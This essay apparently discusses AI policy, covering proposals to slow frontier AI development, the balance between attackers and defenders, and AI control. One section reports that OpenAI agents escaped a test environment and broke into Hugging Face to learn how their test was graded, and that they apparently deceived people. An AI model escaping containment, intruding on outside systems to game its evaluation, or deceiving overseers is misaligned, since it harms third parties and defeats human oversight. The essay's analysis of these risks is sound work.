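In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

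Two months later he outlined a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- AI companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
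- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

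Amodei would combine these with tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models, so the plan includes a good deal of non-proliferation. Anthropic has already delayed training its next model from November to January and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time this would gain. According to the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Anthropic's delayed training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with a lot of uncertainty, but they give a rough sense of scale. Two months is long enough for most hospitals to install an urgent patch, but too short to repeat the ten months of work on DNA screening,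 and it makes almost no difference to a switch in encryption that runs until 2035.

A slowdown helps defenders if it delays the leading company's followers too, either because the rules cover everyone or because the followers make progress by copying the leader. Suppose the leader reaches some hacking ability a year before open models do. If it shares the model with defenders immediately, they have a year to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. If only the leader slows down, by three months, defenders start three months later but the open models may still arrive on the original date, which would leave defenders nine months. Sharing a model with defenders before its general release gives them time more directly.

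The founders see some value in slowing AI development, but not as the main way to keep people safe. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) proposes standards for how AI companies organize and control their work as "a key way to pace the frontier". It also proposes making companies liable for what their agents do. Companies would have no target speed and would move as fast as they could while meeting the standards.

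Lifland thinks even Amodei's plan is far too weak. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because it doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence within a year or two. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) explain in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that voluntary restraint is fragile because a company that slows down alone may lose its position for good, so every company keeps going.

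Other critics distrust the proposals because of who is making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

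### When attacking is easier than defending

Some attacks may always take fewer resources than defending against them. For example, a city has no quick way to make its residents immune to a new virus, and an attacker may need only one unprotected computer to get into a company.

Defenders can prevent a disaster without blocking every attack. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, concludes that policy can change whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. People have predicted a digital catastrophe since at least 2010, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* points out that it hasn't happened, despite a great deal of smaller harm. Several experts told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that familiar security measures could largely control the new threats too.

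This reply works better for software than for biology. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that bioterrorism was no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same defenses work whether or not the attacker uses AI. But AI can increase the number of people who can try. If 100 times as many people could make a dangerous virus, and the same share of them tried, each attempt would have to become 100 times less likely to succeed to keep the risk the same. Checks on DNA orders would help, but with stakes this high there is a strong case for also restricting the most dangerous biological capabilities.

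### If AI systems escape human control

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. OpenAI hadn't released the models, so limiting who could obtain them would not have prevented the attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) presents incidents like this as a step towards AI that people can't stop.

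Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a secure network is harder to break into whether the intruder is a person or an AI. They think OpenAI could have prevented the incident with known methods of AI control, which means limiting what agents can do and monitoring them, even if they are misaligned. They also take some comfort that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and that people found out while the harm was still small.

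But they concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Others are more pessimistic about the same events. Rob Reich, a political scientist, said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* that the agents' apparent deception worried him most. MacCarthy and Beier report that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wasn't sure there would be another warning this clear before it was too late. The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment.

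Resilience should work reasonably well against escaped agents about as capable as the defenders' own AI, but it would be much less reliable against a far more capable system. Defenders also increasingly depend on AI to find bugs and watch networks, and if that AI is misaligned, the defense may fail. So a society that uses AI to become more resilient needs alignment more than the founders' portfolio suggests.

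### When preparation takes too long

Kapoor and Narayanan now say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. If a defense takes five years to develop and a new model arrives every few months, defenders may always be preparing for an outdated model.

Uncertainty about the threat is less of a problem for defenses that don't depend on the details of the attack. A hospital that can restore its records from an offline backup is safer whichever model the intruder used, and clean indoor air reduces the spread of many viruses, including new ones. Governments could begin with slow work, such as replacing old equipment, and leave the quick fixes until they know more about the threat.

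An early start may still not be enough for the slowest work. If a bank needs until 2035 to replace its encryption, a warning in 2028 won't help much unless the bank can speed up the work or other people can delay the attack. The founders have said much more about speeding up the work. If AI keeps improving as quickly as they now expect, slowing AI down deserves a larger share of their work.
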